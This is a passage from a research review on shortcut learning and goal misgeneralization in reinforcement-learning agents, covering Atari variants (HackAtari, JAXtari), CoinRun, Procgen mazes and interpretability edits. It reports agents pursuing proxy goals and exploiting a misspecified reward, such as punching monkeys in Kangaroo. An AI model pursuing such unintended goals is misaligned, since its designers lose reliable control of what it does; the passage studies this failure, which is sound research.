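IMPALA's unchanged score calls for caution. IMPALA was a mediocre player on the original game, conceding about 12 points in each match it won, so its score had less room to fall. But C51 was weaker still on the original and fell from 5 to −13, so a low starting score doesn't prevent a large drop. IMPALA also needed a different software package, and Blüml and colleagues evaluated it on a separate machine. If the modification had failed to take effect there, IMPALA's score would have stayed the same regardless of which cues it used. Its lower score in Breakout with a red paddle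 and ball shows that modifications did take effect for it in at least one other game.

The result also does not prove that IMPALA ignored the opponent. IMPALA might have used the opponent's position to aim. It might also have followed the opponent's paddle when the paddle was moving and the ball when it was not, a policy that would fail if the opponent moved misleadingly.

In Pong, the game that prompted the claim that deep agents consistently rely on shortcuts regardless of the algorithm, one of the six algorithms kept 90% of its lead over random play, though it is unclear why. This result counts against that general claim, which is the conclusion Blüml and colleagues reach. TU Darmstadt's *Current RL agents consistently learn shortcuts*, a summary of this line of research, makes a similar claim in its title.

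### Where the paddle went

All these results are scores. TU Darmstadt adds that agents facing the lazier opponent "select conterintuitive actions", but this describes their behaviour without measuring it. Neither Delfosse and colleagues nor Blüml and colleagues report where the agent's paddle was when it missed the ball.

LazyEnemy would be a good setting in which to measure it, because the opponent's paddle marks one particular wrong place. Let h be the height at which that paddle has stopped and b the height at which the ball arrives on the agent's side. If the agent weighs the two cues as in the shadow game, its paddle ends up at

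y = w·b + (1 − w)·h

and misses the ball's height by (1 − w)·|b − h| pixels. With about 8 pixels to spare, an agent that only copies the opponent (w = 0) returns a ball whose height changes by up to 8 pixels on the way across. One that gives the cues equal weight copes with a change of 16 pixels, and one with w = 0.8 copes with 40.

This may explain why the failing agents scored around −15 rather than −20.6. A pure copier would miss steep shots but still return flat ones, where h and b are nearly equal. A fragile agent might get the same score by missing both kinds. A researcher could tell the two apart by noting b, h and y for each shot in recordings of the matches and fitting the equation to find w. A w near 0 would confirm the shortcut for that network, while a w near 1 with scattered misses would point to some other fault.

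The same recordings would show whether this is goal misgeneralization. Smooth movement to the opponent's height, with the paddle stopping there, would be evidence for it, but jittering or sticking to the edge of the screen would not.

*JAXtari* (2026), a fast reimplementation of the Atari environment, offers other Pong variants besides the lazy opponent that could also help. One randomises the opponent's movement, so an agent that copies the opponent's paddle should follow those random movements. Another shifts the opponent horizontally, which changes the picture but leaves the opponent's vertical position as informative as before. A third turns the background navy blue. If an agent failed against the random opponent but played normally after the other two changes, it would be hard to blame the failure on general fragility, provided that the new background shows up in the agent's greyscale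 input.

In the older *HackAtari* variants where the ball drifts up or down, the opponent keeps following the ball, so the two cues still roughly agree. If an agent that fails on LazyEnemy also fails on these variants, it has at least one weakness that copying the opponent's paddle can't easily explain.

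## Suites of simplified Atari games, with humans as the control

The Breakout, Amidar and Pong studies each altered one game or a handful, so their results may partly reflect the oddities of those games. HackAtari, the software that provides Pong's LazyEnemy variant, makes similar changes across the Atari collection. In a 2025 preprint, Blüml and colleagues used it to test six kinds of pixel-based agent on 17 games. They also asked people to play altered versions of 15 of those games, to check that the changes hadn't simply made the games harder.

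### Overwriting the console's memory

The source code of the original Atari games is proprietary, so researchers cannot edit the rules directly. HackAtari instead overwrites numbers in the console's working memory while a game runs. *HackAtari* illustrates this with Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a busy road. Memory cells 77 to 86 hold the colours of the cars, and writing 0 into all of them turns every car black. Another block of cells controls the cars' movement, and writing the same number into each makes the cars travel at one speed, in a column.

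A memory cell that matches an object's position does not always control it. In Pong, cells 21 and 50 both hold the height of the opponent's paddle. Writing to cell 50 has no effect because the game replaces the value at the next step, but writing to cell 21 changes how the paddle moves. Anyone who builds a variant therefore has to change the values to find out which one controls the paddle, just as researchers have to change a game to find out which cue an agent uses.

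Some variants, such as a different maze, need a single change when the game restarts. Others need a change at every step, for example to keep an enemy switched off. HackAtari can also replace the reward. The 2024 version offered 50 variations on 16 games, and the 2025 version offers more than 224 variations on over 33 games.

### The argument from simplification

Blüml and colleagues wanted variants on which difficulty could not explain a low score. They call a variant a simplification if human players keep or improve their score on it. If the variant were harder in itself, people who had practised on the original should also do worse. If people do as well or better but the agent's score collapses, difficulty for a human player cannot explain the collapse. The researchers conclude that the agents rely on shortcuts and choose the right actions for the wrong reasons.

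That conclusion is too strong for the argument, because an agent could also fail on a simplification if it is fragile, has lost a source of points or lacks a skill. Each variant therefore needs to be examined more closely.

### How the study measured people and agents

The researchers recruited players through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, then played one variation for 15. Of the 160 people who finished, the researchers excluded those who had stopped playing or reported technical problems, leaving 128. Elsewhere the paper gives the number as 134.

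Each agent played 30 episodes of every original game and every variation, 10 for each of three random seeds. There were 32 variations in all. To compare players with very different scores, Blüml and colleagues calculate a performance change:

PC = [(M_mod − R_mod) − (M_orig − R_orig)] / |M_orig − R_orig|

M is the player's score and R is the score from random play, on the modified or original game. The formula gives the change in the player's lead over random play as a percentage of the original lead. A player who does equally well on both versions gets 0%, and one who drops to the level of random play gets −100%.

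In Boxing, for example, DQN scored 92 on the original and −2 when the researchers coloured its boxer red. Random play scored 1.50 on the original and 1.06 on the variant, so

PC = [(−2 − 1.06) − (92 − 1.50)] / 90.50 ≈ −103%

Using an older published figure of 0.1 for random play on both versions would give −102%, so the choice of baseline hardly matters here.

The random-play baseline matters more in Bowling. With only the top two pins in play, IMPALA's score rose from 45 to 62, but random play averaged 90 on that variant, so IMPALA's performance relative to random play fell. Blüml and colleagues report a random score of 63 for ordinary Bowling, which makes the performance change −57%. The older published random score of 23 would make it −230%.

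Subtracting the random score also fails to correct for a change in how many points the game awards. In a variation of Asterix that turns the main character into Obelix, the random score rose from 219 to 2,063. C51's score rose by a similar factor, from 7,766 to 81,812, so C51 may have played no better than in the original game. DQN's score fell from 10,212 to 3,812, even though each object it collected was probably worth more points.

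### What the human scores establish

People's scores rose on 13 of the 15 games and fell on the other two, BankHeist and Ms. Pac-Man. In BankHeist, the player robs banks and flees the police. The variation replaces two of the banks with police cars that constantly chase the player. People's average score fell from 269 to 242, and all five types of agent tested on this variation scored 0. In Ms. Pac-Man, a new maze lowered people's average from 997 to 674. Blüml and colleagues suggest that players were tired, or that they too had settled on a safe route that no longer worked.

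People mostly coped with the variations. It is less certain how much easier they found them than the original games, because everyone played the original first and some of the improvement may come from the extra 15 minutes of practice. A second group that played the original twice would have measured this effect. Unlike the agents, the participants could also read what had changed. The study's example page for Freeway, for instance, includes a notice that all the cars have stopped.

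Most participants were also weak players with little skill to lose. They averaged 460 points in Kangaroo, compared with 3,035 for the professional game testers in an earlier study. In Boxing, people scored −2.75 on the original and −0.93 with the red boxer, both worse than random play. The formula counts this as a gain of 53%, but that is weak evidence of whether the variant is easy for someone who plays Boxing well.

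The confidence intervals for people's scores on the two versions don't overlap in only six games: Asterix, Bowling, Freeway, Kangaroo, River Raid and Seaquest. Each person played both versions, so a paired comparison might find clear gains in more games. But in most of the six, the variation changed how players earn points. River Raid players normally score by shooting targets from a jet, but the variation largely prevents firing and lets them score by dodging enemies. People's average score rose from 2,407 to 13,223, while the average for DQN, which had learned to shoot, fell from 14,030 to 757.

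Blüml and colleagues picked 15 variations on which most agents' scores fell and on which they expected people's scores to hold or rise. The agents' losses on these 15 therefore cannot be used to estimate how often agents fail on simplifications in general.

### Training an agent on the variation

A variation can be easy for people but hard for a learning algorithm, or the reverse. The 2024 study *HackAtari* makes it possible to check this by reporting scores for PPO agents trained on the original game and for others trained on the variation, each for 10 million frames. Some of the human scores are averages over only three players.

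| Variation | PPO trained on original, tested on original | PPO trained on original, tested on variation | PPO trained and tested on variation | People, original | People, variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, one arm disabled | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 | −12.8 |
| Donkey Kong, no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 | 7,320 | 50,000 |
| Freeway, cars aligned | 31.4 | 20.4 | 29.1 | 21.7 | 22.4 |
| Freeway, cars all one colour | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7 | 29.3 |
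| Frostbite, ice blocks static | 313 | 265 | 991 | 4,916 | 29,360 |
| Kangaroo, no danger | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 | 6,149 |
| Space Invaders, no shields | 724 | 496 | 1,181 | 640 | 726 |

In six of the eight rows, PPO could learn the variation about as well as the original, or better. It also learned to win on LazyEnemy, with a score of 18.1. For these games, the first agent's lower score reflects what it had learned on the original, not a limit of the algorithm. Boxing with one arm was harder for people, but PPO could manage it after training. In Donkey Kong and Kangaroo, people did much better without the dangers, but PPO did not learn to score points.

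The Ms. Pac-Man row is the best evidence for a shortcut in this table. The new maze was no harder for PPO to learn, yet the agent trained on the usual maze lost most of its score in the new one. *HackAtari* attributes this to the agents following a remembered pattern instead of navigating. The shortcut hypothesis would be that the agent uses its position on the screen to decide when to turn, whereas a competent player would use the walls. Both cues lead to the same turns as long as the maze stays the same.

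The score alone doesn't confirm this hypothesis, since the network might play poorly simply because the maze is unfamiliar. If the hypothesis is right, the agent should try to turn in the new maze where the old maze had an opening, but neither study reports where the agents turned.

### Parked cars, shifted shields and easy targets

Two Freeway variations in the 2025 study stop all the cars, but they had opposite effects on PPO. In one, which also moves some of the cars to set positions, PPO's score fell from 31 to about 7, while people's doubled from 18 to 36. The other, judging by its name, stops the cars at the edge of the screen. PPO's score rose to 39 in that variation, so motionless cars alone did not disrupt it.

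PPO may have learned to wait until a nearby car has passed, which never happens if the car is parked. It would then be using the intended cue, the position of the cars, but with a rule that assumes the cars keep moving. Recordings of the chicken waiting below the same parked car for most of the game would support this explanation.

The table below gives scores for two shooting games. In Space Invaders, shields protect the player's cannon from alien fire, and the variations move them one or three pixels to the right. In StarGunner, the variation holds some of the flying enemies still.

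| Agent | Space Invaders, original | Shields moved 1 pixel | Shields moved 3 pixels | StarGunner, original | Flying enemies static |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 4,173 | 1,314 | 475 | 59,269 | 235,031 |
| C51 | – | – | – | 31,894 | 24,856 |
| PPO | 1,406 | 1,533 | 1,158 | 29,288 | 4,244 |
| IMPALA | 11,514 | 10,415 | 8,252 | 166,881 | 878,106 |
| i-DQN | 3,225 | 3,853 | 1,037 | 55,411 | 68,684 |
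| M-DQN | 6,183 | 2,863 | 820 | 63,181 | 190,569 |

When the shields were moved three pixels, DQN lost 91% of its lead over random play, M-DQN 89% and i-DQN 70%. PPO lost 19% and IMPALA 29%, but each agent's confidence intervals for the two versions overlap. People scored 238 on the original and 287 with the shields moved. The screen is 160 pixels wide and is usually scaled down to 84 for the agent, so the shift is only about one and a half pixels in its input.

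Like moving the shadow in the invented game, this variation shifts a possible cue by a known distance. An agent that uses the shields to position itself should stand three pixels farther right. An agent that has memorised screen positions should stand where it always did, where a shield may now block its shots or no longer protect it. Both would probably lose points, so the scores cannot distinguish the two agents, but the cannon's position could. Moving the shields left as well would show whether the cannon reliably follows them.

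StarGunner is an exception to the claim in the preprint's abstract that agents "systematically exhibit huge performance drops" on simpler versions. When the flyers were static, DQN's performance rose by about 300%, M-DQN's by 204% and IMPALA's by 428%. These agents apparently aimed well enough to benefit from easier targets. PPO's performance fell by 87% on the same variation, so it either was more fragile or relied on the flyers' movement. Blüml and colleagues did not test people on this variation.

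### New looks for old objects

Several variations change only how the game looks. In Amidar, one changes the player character's appearance and another makes all the enemies look like pigs. When the player character looked different, PPO's score fell from 1,052 to 271, while i-DQN's fell from 666 to 529, which is within the uncertainty. When the enemies looked like pigs, PPO scored 1,313 and i-DQN scored 70.

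The two agents have opposite weaknesses, so neither change is more disruptive for networks in general. PPO seems to depend on the usual look of the player, and i-DQN on the usual look of the enemies. Playing well requires following both, so these weaknesses don't show that either agent ignored the intended cues. As with Breakout's red ball, each agent may have followed the right object but recognised it only in its original form.

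Changing the colours in River Raid made every agent score below random play. DQN fell from 14,030 to 439 and IMPALA from 17,421 to 721, while random play scored 1,476 with the new colours. The agents may have misread the scene and steered into obstacles, or they may have been unable to read it and repeated one bad move. There is no human score for this variation. It is also unclear whether the river and its banks were still easy to tell apart in the grey levels that the networks received.

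### Kangaroo without monkeys

Delfosse and colleagues read a decision tree for Kangaroo and found that it had the agent punch monkeys, which earns more than reaching the joey. The NoDanger variation removes the monkeys and their coconuts. The table shows how the pixel-based agents' scores changed in this variation and in a similar one of Seaquest, the submarine game, that removes its enemies.

| Player | Kangaroo, original | No monkeys or coconuts | Seaquest, original | No enemies |
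|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 9,669 | 19 | 5,916 | 268 |
| C51 | 7,456 | 6 | 123,623 | 0 |
| PPO | 13,525 | 0 | 1,836 | 0 |
| IMPALA | 6,244 | 0 | 951 | 0 |
| i-DQN | 14,269 | 15 | 6,336 | 1,134 |
| M-DQN | 13,588 | 81 | 18,170 | 1,392 |
| People | 460 | 2,431 | 2,626 | 12,192 |
| Random play | 0 | 0 | 70 | 0 |

The agents' habit of punching comes from a misspecified reward, since the score favours something other than what people consider the aim of the game. It is not a shortcut in the sense of relying on the wrong cue, because a player should look for a nearby monkey before punching, and each successful punch does score.

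*HackAtari* adds some evidence for this reading. It reports that reducing the reward for aggressive actions and increasing the reward for reaching the joey produces a policy closer to the game's original aim. Changing only the reward leaves the screen and its cues the same, so the change in behaviour comes from the reward.

The loss of points for punching cannot by itself explain the drop to zero on NoDanger. People averaged 2,431 on this variation, so at least that many points were still available from fruit and the joey, but the agents collected almost none of them.

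The most likely reason is that they had never learned to climb to the joey. *HackAtari* gives this explanation for its PPO agents, which had not been rewarded for doing so during training. PPO agents trained on NoDanger from the start also scored 0, which supports this explanation, because they had never seen monkeys and so could not have learned to rely on them. Random play scores 0 as well, so an agent that begins by trying random moves finds no points to learn from. NoDanger is easier than the original for a person who knows what a ladder is for, but it removes the only points that PPO can easily reach.

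The Kangaroo result therefore combines a misspecified reward, a lost source of points and a missing skill, and isn't evidence of a shortcut. This conclusion could change if recordings showed that the agents regularly reached the joey in the original game and stopped climbing only when the monkeys were gone. In that case, the agents might have used the monkeys as a cue for climbing, or removing the monkeys might have disrupted a fragile policy. Blüml and colleagues report only scores, which don't show whether the agents behaved this way.

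### Seaquest without enemies

In Seaquest, the player shoots enemies and can rescue divers. The variation again removes the enemies, which are the agents' main source of points. People averaged 12,192 on it, more than four times their score on the original, so the game must reward something besides shooting. They presumably earned those points by bringing divers to the surface, although *HackAtari* states that the original game rewards only shooting and not rescues.

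The reward is therefore less of a problem than in Kangaroo, because the game does give many points for rescues. Most agents had found another way to score. C51 scored over 120,000 points on the original and zero on the variation, which suggests that nearly all its points came from shooting. i-DQN and M-DQN still averaged above 1,000 on the variation, so they apparently completed some rescues.

A test for a shortcut would have to keep the shooting and change a cue. For example, researchers could make an enemy appear at an unusual depth and see whether the agent aims at it or at the place where one usually appears. Removing all the enemies instead tests whether the agent has a second way to score, which is also worth knowing.

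### Are people a neutral control?

People bring knowledge to a new game that an agent has to acquire from scratch. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues measured how much this knowledge helps. They built a simple platform game, then made versions that kept the same rules and layout but hid different kinds of visual information. In some versions, players couldn't recognise objects by their appearance. In others, they couldn't tell objects from the background, or use appearance to tell which things behaved alike.

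When the researchers redrew the textures to make familiar objects unrecognisable, people took about twice as long to finish. A reinforcement learning agent needed about the same amount of training play on both versions. Hiding more of the familiar cues increased people's playing time from about two minutes to over 20.

A change can make a game much harder for people but barely affect a learning algorithm. HackAtari's simplifications tend to affect algorithms more than people, because the researchers chose them partly with human abilities in mind. A human player knows that a red boxer is still a boxer, and can guess the aim from seeing a ladder and a joey even when nothing on the way gives points.

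Dubey and colleagues trained their agents from scratch on each version, whereas HackAtari tests agents without further training. Their result therefore doesn't predict that an agent trained on the original textures would cope with the new ones, and the agents' trouble with new colours in River Raid suggests that it might not. The result does show that how easy a game is for people doesn't measure its difficulty in general, so a human control cannot replace an agent trained on the variation.

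### Games with editable source code

Some of the missing tests are impossible in HackAtari because the console's memory doesn't contain everything on the screen. In Kangaroo, for example, it doesn't contain the ladders' positions. *JAXtari* removes this limit by rewriting the games' rules in editable code, so far for at least 45 games. A researcher can move the ladders, swap images, or change how objects behave. Some changes are built into the game before it starts, while others adjust its state after each step.

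The rewritten games imitate the originals but don't match them exactly. To find discrepancies, the developers had one language model compile each game's rules from manuals and documentation, and a second compare those rules with the code. People then played the two versions side by side. In Frostbite, where the player builds an igloo, reversing the drift of the ice normally removes a block from it. The second model flagged that the new code removed no block once the igloo was complete, and a human player confirmed that the original game does the same. PPO's learning curves were also similar in both versions. But small differences in timing can disrupt a trained network, so researchers have to train new agents for JAXtari instead of reusing those trained on the emulator.

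Training is now much faster. A PPO agent that takes pixels as input can complete 100 million steps in under an hour on one graphics processor, which makes it practical to train a separate agent on each variation as a control. The 2024 study included this control, but the 2025 study did not include it for its pixel-based agents.

The developers trained PPO for 10 million steps on 15 unmodified games and tested it on modified versions without further training. Performance fell on most combinations of game and modification and improved on only a few. On several games, changing only the visuals was enough to make the agents that saw pixels fail. *JAXtari* also reports that agents exploit the same shortcuts as on the emulator, and names Kangaroo and BankHeist as examples, though the Kangaroo case is better described as a misspecified reward.

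These results agree with those of Blüml and colleagues, but they are weaker evidence about shortcuts because there was no human study to show which modifications make a game easier. The developers also switched off sticky actions, which randomly repeat an agent's previous move, so their agents may have memorised sequences more readily.

Some of the benchmark's modifications change the reward. One modification of Asteroids, for example, punishes shooting. An agent trained on the ordinary game has no way to know this, so it will keep shooting and score less, even if it plays exactly as before. The lower score is therefore not evidence of which cues it used. *JAXtari* warns that not every modification is a meaningful test of generalisation, and recommends reporting reward changes separately from simplifications and visual changes.

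Moving Kangaroo's ladders would be more informative. An agent that looks for a ladder should walk to its new position, while one that has memorised the route should try to climb where the ladder used to be. The test requires an agent that reliably reaches the joey, so researchers would probably have to correct the reward before looking for a shortcut.

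## Procgen levels that move the goal away from its usual place

Agents scored lower on many Atari variants, but researchers could not tell from the score alone which fault was responsible. Procgen agents are better suited to this test because they train on thousands of different levels, so a new layout rarely disrupts their play. If an agent still navigates well after researchers move the goal, they can see where it goes.

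### Two ways for a level to be new

CoinRun is a platform game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game with the character starting at the far left of every level and the coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle is fatal, and only collecting the coin earns reward.

A level may be new only because its layout did not appear in training. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) tested CoinRun agents on such levels, with two agents for each training-set size. All of the agents completed more than 99% of the levels they had trained on. On unseen levels, agents trained on 100 levels completed 62% to 64%, those trained on 1,000 completed 73% to 75%, and those trained on 100,000 completed over 99%. Cobbe and colleagues found the same gap between training and unseen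 levels across Procgen, and training on more levels closes it.

A level may also be new because it breaks a pattern that every training level shared. CoinRun's generator always puts the coin at the right-hand end, so an agent that heads for the coin and one that heads for the end could both complete 99% of the unseen levels.

### CoinRun with the coin moved

Langosco and colleagues trained PPO agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, with the coin always against a wall at the right-hand end. For the test levels, they changed the generator to put the coin in a random place that the agent could reach. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

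The failure is worse than it looks from the score, because the coin often lies in the agent's path. To measure the role of luck, Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would touch the coin if the coin were invisible. Their agent missed the coin less often than this calculation predicts, so the coin may have had some influence.

The 2023 paper *CoinRun* reports that an agent trained in the same way collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that this small advantage may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, and reports that the agent ran right past the coin without seeking it out. Most of the 59% success rate was therefore probably accidental, rather than a sign that the agent partly understood the task.

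This behaviour could also mean that the agent was heading for the tall wall where the coin used to be, rather than just moving right. Langosco and colleagues found some support for this idea in the critic, the part of the agent that estimates future reward. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. A saliency map of the critic's output highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin.

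They tested the idea by making the wall permeable. An agent drawn to the wall should stop there, or come back after passing through it. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right, even though the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall. The critic and the part of the agent that chooses actions had learned different things, so a prediction of the agent's behaviour based on the critic's saliency map would have been wrong.

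### How often the coin has to move in training

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents on mixtures of ordinary levels and levels with the coin in a random place. Moving the coin in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour in the test, and moving it in more levels improved their behaviour further.

Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment but spread the coins evenly over the rightmost 20% of each training level. The agent coped with coins anywhere in a level, although it had never seen one in the left or middle part. The training levels therefore only had to separate the coin from the end of the level often enough for the difference to affect training, without covering every position the coin could take later.

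The 2% figure is much lower than the share of counterexamples that Yang and colleagues needed in their language model experiment, where a misleading cue still had an effect when it was right 80% of the time. One possible reason is that a CoinRun agent that misses the coin gets no reward for that level, while the language model could make a needless search and still answer correctly.

### Cheese in a maze

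In Procgen's Maze game, a mouse looks for a piece of cheese. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent with the cheese always in the upper right corner, then put the cheese in random places. The agent ignored it and went to the upper right corner.

They then trained further agents with the cheese placed at random inside a square region in that corner, and varied the region's width from 1 to 16. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere, but they kept relying on location until the region was quite large. This result is less encouraging than the one from CoinRun. With a wider region, the cheese is not always in the exact corner, but heading for the upper right still brings the mouse close to it in every training maze.

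A second maze experiment removed position as a cue by putting the training target, a yellow diagonal line, in a random place. In the test, the maze contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, so the agent had to choose between the familiar colour and the familiar shape. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting mazes where it had to cross the line to reach the gem.

This is a mistake only if the designer wanted the agent to collect lines. The training reward was equally consistent with collecting yellow things. The test used only one pair of objects, so it can't establish that such agents prefer colour to shape in general.

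### Keys and chests

Langosco and colleagues adapted another Procgen game, Heist, so that the agent collects keys to open chests and earns reward only for opening chests. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful, while the test levels had twice as many keys as chests.

In the test levels, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. The top right corner of the screen showed pictures of the keys it already held, and occasionally the agent was distracted by these and spent the rest of the episode trying to collect them. Langosco and colleagues describe its goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests.

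Unlike the coin and the end of the level, keys and reward did not coincide perfectly in training. Collecting a key was a step towards the reward, and the agent came to treat keys as valuable in themselves. Training also did little to discourage delay, because Langosco and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.999, at which a detour of 100 steps lowers the value of the next chest by only about 10%.

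The agent's average reward was much lower in the test levels than in training. This difference is weaker evidence than the detours, because the two kinds of level may also have differed in how many chests the agent could open.

### Why skill at the wrong goal is good evidence

When an agent's score collapses, as most agents' scores did on Pong's LazyEnemy variant, it is always possible that the agent is fragile to any change in the game. The CoinRun agent, however, kept jumping over gaps and dodging enemies after the coin was moved, and it ended up where the coin used to be. An agent confused by an unfamiliar picture would be unlikely to keep playing that well, and even less likely to reach the coin's old location.

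In a presentation of their work, Langosco and colleagues illustrate the other kind of failure with a change of contrast. The change corrupts what the agent sees, so the agent loses its ability to play.

To check that their definition of goal misgeneralization separates the two kinds of failure, they applied its comparison of probabilities to paths in a 20-by-20 grid. Paths that led efficiently to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of coming from a goal-directed agent. For paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route, the probability was 0.07.

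The researchers generated these paths from simple rules, so they were checking the definition rather than testing trained agents. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger games. In CoinRun and the mazes, the claim that an agent pursued a goal is based on watching it play.

The agent's continued skill doesn't rule out a failure to recognise the intended cue. It may run past the coin because it doesn't recognise a coin that isn't beside a wall, and the Breakout agents that couldn't play with a red ball may have had a similar problem. Each proposed goal also needs its own test, since "move right" and "move to the wall" predicted the same behaviour until the test with the permeable wall.

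### Blinding a CoinRun agent to one hazard

Hilton and colleagues first examined the network of a CoinRun agent trained for about two billion steps, then used what they found to predict the agent's behaviour. In a middle layer, they grouped activity that tended to occur together and calculated how each group affected the critic's estimate. Some groups appeared to detect objects such as buzzsaws, enemies and coins.

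If a group detects buzzsaws, disabling it should make the agent run into buzzsaws without changing how the agent deals with other hazards. Hilton and colleagues edited the network's weights to blind the agent to buzzsaws and, in a separate edit, to enemies moving left. They tested each version on 10,000 levels, and also tested the original agent on levels with invisible buzzsaws. The table shows the percentage of levels failed, by cause.

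| Agent and levels | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Edited to ignore buzzsaws | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Edited to ignore enemies moving left | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original agent, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The first edit had the effect the researchers predicted. The second also increased collisions with enemies moving right, perhaps because enemies can turn around. The invisible buzzsaws show how often an agent that can't see buzzsaws at all would hit them. The first edit raised the original agent's failure rate by about 39% as much as making the buzzsaws invisible did, so the network must have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws that the researchers had not found.

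These results are good evidence that the agent used an intended cue, the sight of a buzzsaw, to avoid buzzsaws. They don't show whether it was heading for the coin or for the end of the level, because they concern only hazards. One accidental observation is more relevant to that question. The critic's estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step when a curved yellow-brown shape in the background appeared next to a wall, and Hilton and colleagues concluded that the network had mistaken it for a coin. Their critic therefore apparently responded to coins, whereas the one trained by Langosco and colleagues did not. The two agents differed in training time, network and version of the game, and any of these could explain the difference.

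Hilton and colleagues also propose a "diversity hypothesis", that a network tends to develop features people can interpret at a given scale of detail when its training levels vary enough at that scale. When they trained an agent on only 100 levels, its features picked out irrelevant background objects, and its estimate of success rose smoothly as if it had memorised the number of steps left. They call the hypothesis "highly unproven", but it fits the moved-coin results, since ordinary CoinRun levels vary the arrangement of obstacles but always put the coin at the end.

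### A maze agent that often found the cheese

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of the maze agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained. In its training mazes, the cheese was in the top-right five-by-five block of squares. If the agent only went to the corner, it would miss any cheese that required a different route.

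Mini and colleagues sampled 10,000 mazes with the cheese in any position. They kept those with a decision square, where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate, and discarded those with the cheese inside the block where it appeared during training. In the remaining 5,239 mazes, the agent reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. It can't have come across the cheese on its way to the corner, because the two routes had already separated and the mazes have no loops.

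This agent therefore did not simply go to the corner, and in some mazes it reached neither the corner nor the cheese. The agents trained with the cheese in the corner square or in a two-by-two block there can be described as simply going to the corner, since they did not pursue cheese outside the top-right area.

Three distances helped to predict which way the agent would go:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right corner
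- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

The agent was more likely to go for the cheese when these distances were small. A statistical model using all three distances predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would.

The third distance ignores walls, which a mouse in a maze can't walk through. An ideal player would go by the number of steps to the cheese, not by how close it looks. Mini and colleagues suggest that the sight of nearby cheese attracts the agent, but the evidence is thin. Leaving this distance out of the model lowers the model's accuracy only to 81.7%, and in agents trained with other cheese regions the distance often had close to zero influence.

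### Moving the cheese inside the network

Mini and colleagues then looked for the part of the network that recorded where the cheese was. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers laid over the maze. They inspected these channels by eye and identified eleven whose activity followed the cheese when they moved it.

If the eleven channels record only the position of the cheese, replacing their contents with those from a different maze should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both. When it is in a different place, the agent should act as if the cheese had moved. Across 200 mazes, the replacement changed the agent's preferred move at the decision square 40% of the time when the positions differed and 11% of the time when they matched. The channels therefore carried the position of the cheese, but the changes when the positions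 matched suggest that they also carried other information.

In another test, they set a single number in one channel to a high value, as though the cheese were at that spot. The agent often went towards the chosen place, even though nothing on the screen had changed. To measure this control, they took the probability of each correct move along the direct path to the chosen square and averaged these probabilities geometrically:

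P = (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₜ)^(1/t)

In mazes of 13 by 13 squares with the cheese removed, the average probability per move was 0.647 after editing one channel and 0.695 after editing all eleven. At 0.65 per move, the agent would have only about a 1% chance of completing a ten-step path without a detour, so the researchers could influence the agent but not steer it reliably. Squares far from the route to the top right corner were especially hard to target. Placing real cheese on a square worked better than any of the edits, which suggests that the network had other ways of tracking cheese.

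Finally, they recorded the layer's activity with and without the cheese and subtracted the difference while the agent played. The agent then often behaved as if the cheese were hidden. Adding the difference didn't make it seek cheese any more strongly. A similar adjustment for the corner increased the agent's attraction to the corner when added but did not reduce it when subtracted. If the strength of each goal could be simply turned up or down in the network, both adding and subtracting should have worked.

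An edit inside the network has an advantage over a modified maze, because an unfamiliar picture can't explain its effects. But the edit may cause a similar problem by creating activity that never occurs in normal play. Replacing the channels' activity with activity from a real maze reduces this risk, since that activity does occur in play, even if the combination is new.

Like the averager in the invented game with the falling object, the agent responded to both cues. But it usually went to either the cheese or the corner, depending on the maze, instead of settling halfway between them as a fixed average would suggest. A test with only a few mazes could have supported either "it follows the cheese" or "it goes to the corner".

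### Training on the levels an agent gets wrong

Moving the goal in a few training levels can prevent the failure, so a natural remedy is to find such levels and use them more often. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* examines when ordinary training uses too few of them. Suppose the best possible return is 1 in every maze, and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of the training mazes. A policy that always goes to the corner earns an average of at least 0.99. Training that only gets within 0.01 of the best average return may settle on this policy, because its failures are too rare to lower the average by more than that.

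Those failures show up as regret, the shortfall from the best possible return in a given level. If the agent walks to an empty corner of a maze and never gets the cheese, its regret is 1. A training method that searches for high-regret levels should therefore keep presenting such mazes until the agent learns to look for the cheese.

The researchers tested this in three small grid games based on those of Langosco and colleagues. The cheese is usually in the top left corner in the first game and on a dish in the second. The third game usually has 3 keys and 10 chests, but in the test it has 10 keys and 3 chests. They varied the share of training levels that separate the intended goal from the misleading one, from 0.001% to 10%.

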